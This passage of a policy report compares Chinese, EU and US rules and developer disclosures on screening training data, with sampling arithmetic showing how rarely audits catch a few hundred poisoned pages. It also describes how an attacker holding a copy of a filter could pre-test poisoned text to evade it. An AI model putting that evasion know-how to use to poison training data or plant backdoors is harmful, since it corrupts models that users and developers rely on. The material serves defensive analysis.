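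GB/T 45652 is less strict about poisoned data than about unlawful content. Developers "shall" filter out unlawful content, but they "should" look for poisoned data and repair or remove it. Assessors treat the check for poison as optional, so a developer can pass without it. GB/T 45654 does require regular inspections of the model for backdoors. It suggests removing them by fine-tuning or unlearning, but backdoors survived fine-tuning in several of the experiments described earlier.

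### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

Neither standard sets a sample size for a single source. A developer considering a forum with two million pages might sample 4,000 of them, the number used in the final test. The forum would fail if more than 200 of the sampled pages were unlawful.

| Unlawful share of the whole forum | Unlawful pages expected in the sample | Chance that the forum fails |
|---|---|---|
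| 4% | 160 | about 0.1% |
| 5% | 200 | about 48% |
| 6% | 240 | over 99% |

With a sample of this size, the developer can therefore very reliably distinguish a forum just below the limit from one just above it, as long as the reviewers judge each page correctly. But if the developer checked only 100 pages, a forum with 6% unlawful content would pass about 44% of the time.

Now suppose that an attacker has planted 250 poisoned pages on the forum, a share p of 0.0125%. The chance that a sample of n pages contains at least one of them is

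1 − (1 − p)^n

For 4,000 pages this is about 39%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the page as poisoned, which is difficult if its trigger looks ordinary. Even then, the forum would pass, because its share of poison is 1/400 of the limit.

The final test has even less chance of finding the poison. If the 250 pages were part of a corpus of one billion documents, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, people would have to check about 12 million documents, or roughly 100 working years for one person at a minute each. The automated check of 100 million documents would include about 25 poisoned pages, but software that looks for unlawful content would have no particular reason to flag them. The software could also flag up to two million documents without the corpus failing the test.

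Sampling works better when the poison is concentrated. If every page of an attacker's website is poisoned, any page a reviewer checks from it will be poisoned. But this helps only if the developer checks that website separately, and it is unclear whether the standards require this. GB/T 45652 requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. If every website counted as a source, a corpus could draw on at most 100 websites per language. The rule is more practical if a large collection such as Common Crawl counts as one source, but then the attacker's website would be pooled with millions of others.

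### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

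On the form, providers give the size of their data in very broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text. They also give the types of source and the most relevant domain names crawled, and describe how they respect copyright holders' wishes. For screening, they need to give only a "general description" of the measures taken to remove illegal content. They don't have to report thresholds or amounts removed, and the form has no question about poisoned data.

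The template complements the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* calls "a voluntary compliance mechanism". Companies that sign the code document their data in more detail, including any methods they use to detect illegal material and unlawfully processed personal data. They give this information to regulators on request and do not have to publish it. For the most capable models, the code also lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure and calls on signatories to check the data for signs of tampering.

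European data-protection law is also binding, and it applies to personal data even if the data were public. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Leakage tests like those described earlier can therefore help to show whether the law still applies to a finished model. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. It guides those regulators but sets no maximum leakage rate. They decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and can consider how the developer selected and filtered the data.

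### Advice from security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise developers to use trustworthy sources, verify files with hashes and signatures, and look for anomalous data before training. Of the official texts compared here, only this one focuses on attackers who tamper with data, but it isn't binding and sets no threshold that data must meet.

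Two advisory documents cover poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that affects only chosen inputs or plants a backdoor. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of ten major risks for language-model applications and advises developers to track where their data came from.

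| Text | Status | Treatment of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45652 | Recommended standard | Developers should look for poisoned data, but the assessment item is optional |
| GB/T 45654 | Recommended standard | Developers must inspect models for backdoors |
| EU summary template | Binding | No question about poisoning |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers of the most capable models check data for tampering |
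| *AI Data Security* | Advice | Developers verify data and look for anomalies |

### What developers disclose

The developers of the leading closed models name some of their screening steps but reveal little about how well those steps work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the removal of illegal content in a single sentence, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It contains no thresholds, amounts removed or test results. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The card for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 seems to add no detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the card's training section and those of earlier cards.

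The Opus 5 summary is also vague about sources. In the part of the form for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as mathematics sites and technical documentation, and domain endings, such as .com and .org. If a researcher discovered a network of poisoned websites, these entries would not help them find out whether Claude had trained on it.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, is somewhat more specific and names the kinds of site the company excludes and its methods for finding illegal material. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 also described filters that reduce the amount of personal information. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which predates Gemini 4, lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. These descriptions show that the companies screen their data, but they would be equally true of a filter with 50% recall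 and one with 99% recall.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and at Mozilla grade the EU summaries for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the project, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the grades. By December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, and Gemini 3 Pro's received a C. Most of the highest grades went to small or openly documented models. Apertus, the open Swiss model, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

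The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one, 14 of them from Google. Some of these summaries may exist, because providers have no standard place to publish them and the researchers say finding them was their biggest difficulty. The grades also reflect how well a summary helps people exercise their rights, such as copyright, so a high grade doesn't mean the developer screens its data well.

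Reports on open models and datasets contain much more of what an outsider would need to judge a filter.

| Documentation | Threshold | Amount removed or masked | Test on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 summary | None | None | None |
| Dolma | Pages with six or more personal items dropped | 0.001% of documents dropped, 0.02% masked | General performance |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Classifier score of 0.0105 | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Knowledge of dangerous biology, and resistance to retraining |

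This detail lets other researchers find faults. For instance, the team at CISPA rebuilt three public pipelines and showed that they barely distinguish poisoned text from real text. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the filters behind Claude, GPT or Gemini. But publishing a pipeline does not show that it stops attacks. The Dolma team, for example, tested whether masking made its models less capable but not whether it reduced leakage.

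### Should developers publish their filters?

The main security argument for keeping filter details secret is that an attacker with a copy of the filter can test poisoned text before planting it. In the earlier example of a filter with 99% recall, the attacker had to plant 25,000 documents for about 250 to get through. With a copy of the filter, they could discard every draft it flags and plant 250 that pass. Secrecy would make this attack 100 times as large, and therefore easier to notice. In experiments on TraceGuard, the image-and-text filter described earlier, attackers who knew how the filter worked could also sometimes evade it.

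Secrecy helps more when the filter is unusual. Attackers can practise on public filters, and poison that passes several of them may well pass a private one built in a similar way. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge of the filters with them. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A filter has no such key to replace, so a developer who relies on secrecy may have to rebuild the filter if its details leak.

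The argument for disclosure is that nobody can check an undisclosed filter, and developers can be wrong about how well their own filters work. Chen and colleagues, for example, discovered that their two-stage weapons filter was ineffective only after training models on the filtered data. A company that skipped that step could honestly report that it used a two-stage classifier, and readers couldn't tell that it didn't work. Without disclosure, outsiders also can't see which harmless text a filter removes by mistake.

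The argument for secrecy applies mainly to poisoning. People who post their phone numbers online are not trying to get them past a filter, so a developer that publishes its filter's recall for phone numbers gives attackers little help. Methods and results for filtering weapons knowledge are also fairly safe to publish, but a list of the technical terms that best identify dangerous papers could help someone search for them.

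Even for poisoning, developers could publish a filter's recall on planted test documents, its false-positive rate, and how much text it removed, while keeping the classifier, its threshold and the test documents private. An attacker who learned that recall was 99% would know roughly how many documents to plant, but not how to write ones that pass. The public would still have to trust the developer's choice of test documents, because a filter can catch familiar styles of poisoned text and completely miss a new one.

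An independent assessor could reduce that problem by writing the test documents and planting them in the data without telling the team that runs the filter. The Chinese standards already provide for outside assessors who inspect a developer's records and draw samples from its data in private. These assessors count unlawful content in the samples. If they also planted test documents, they could measure how much poison the filter misses.
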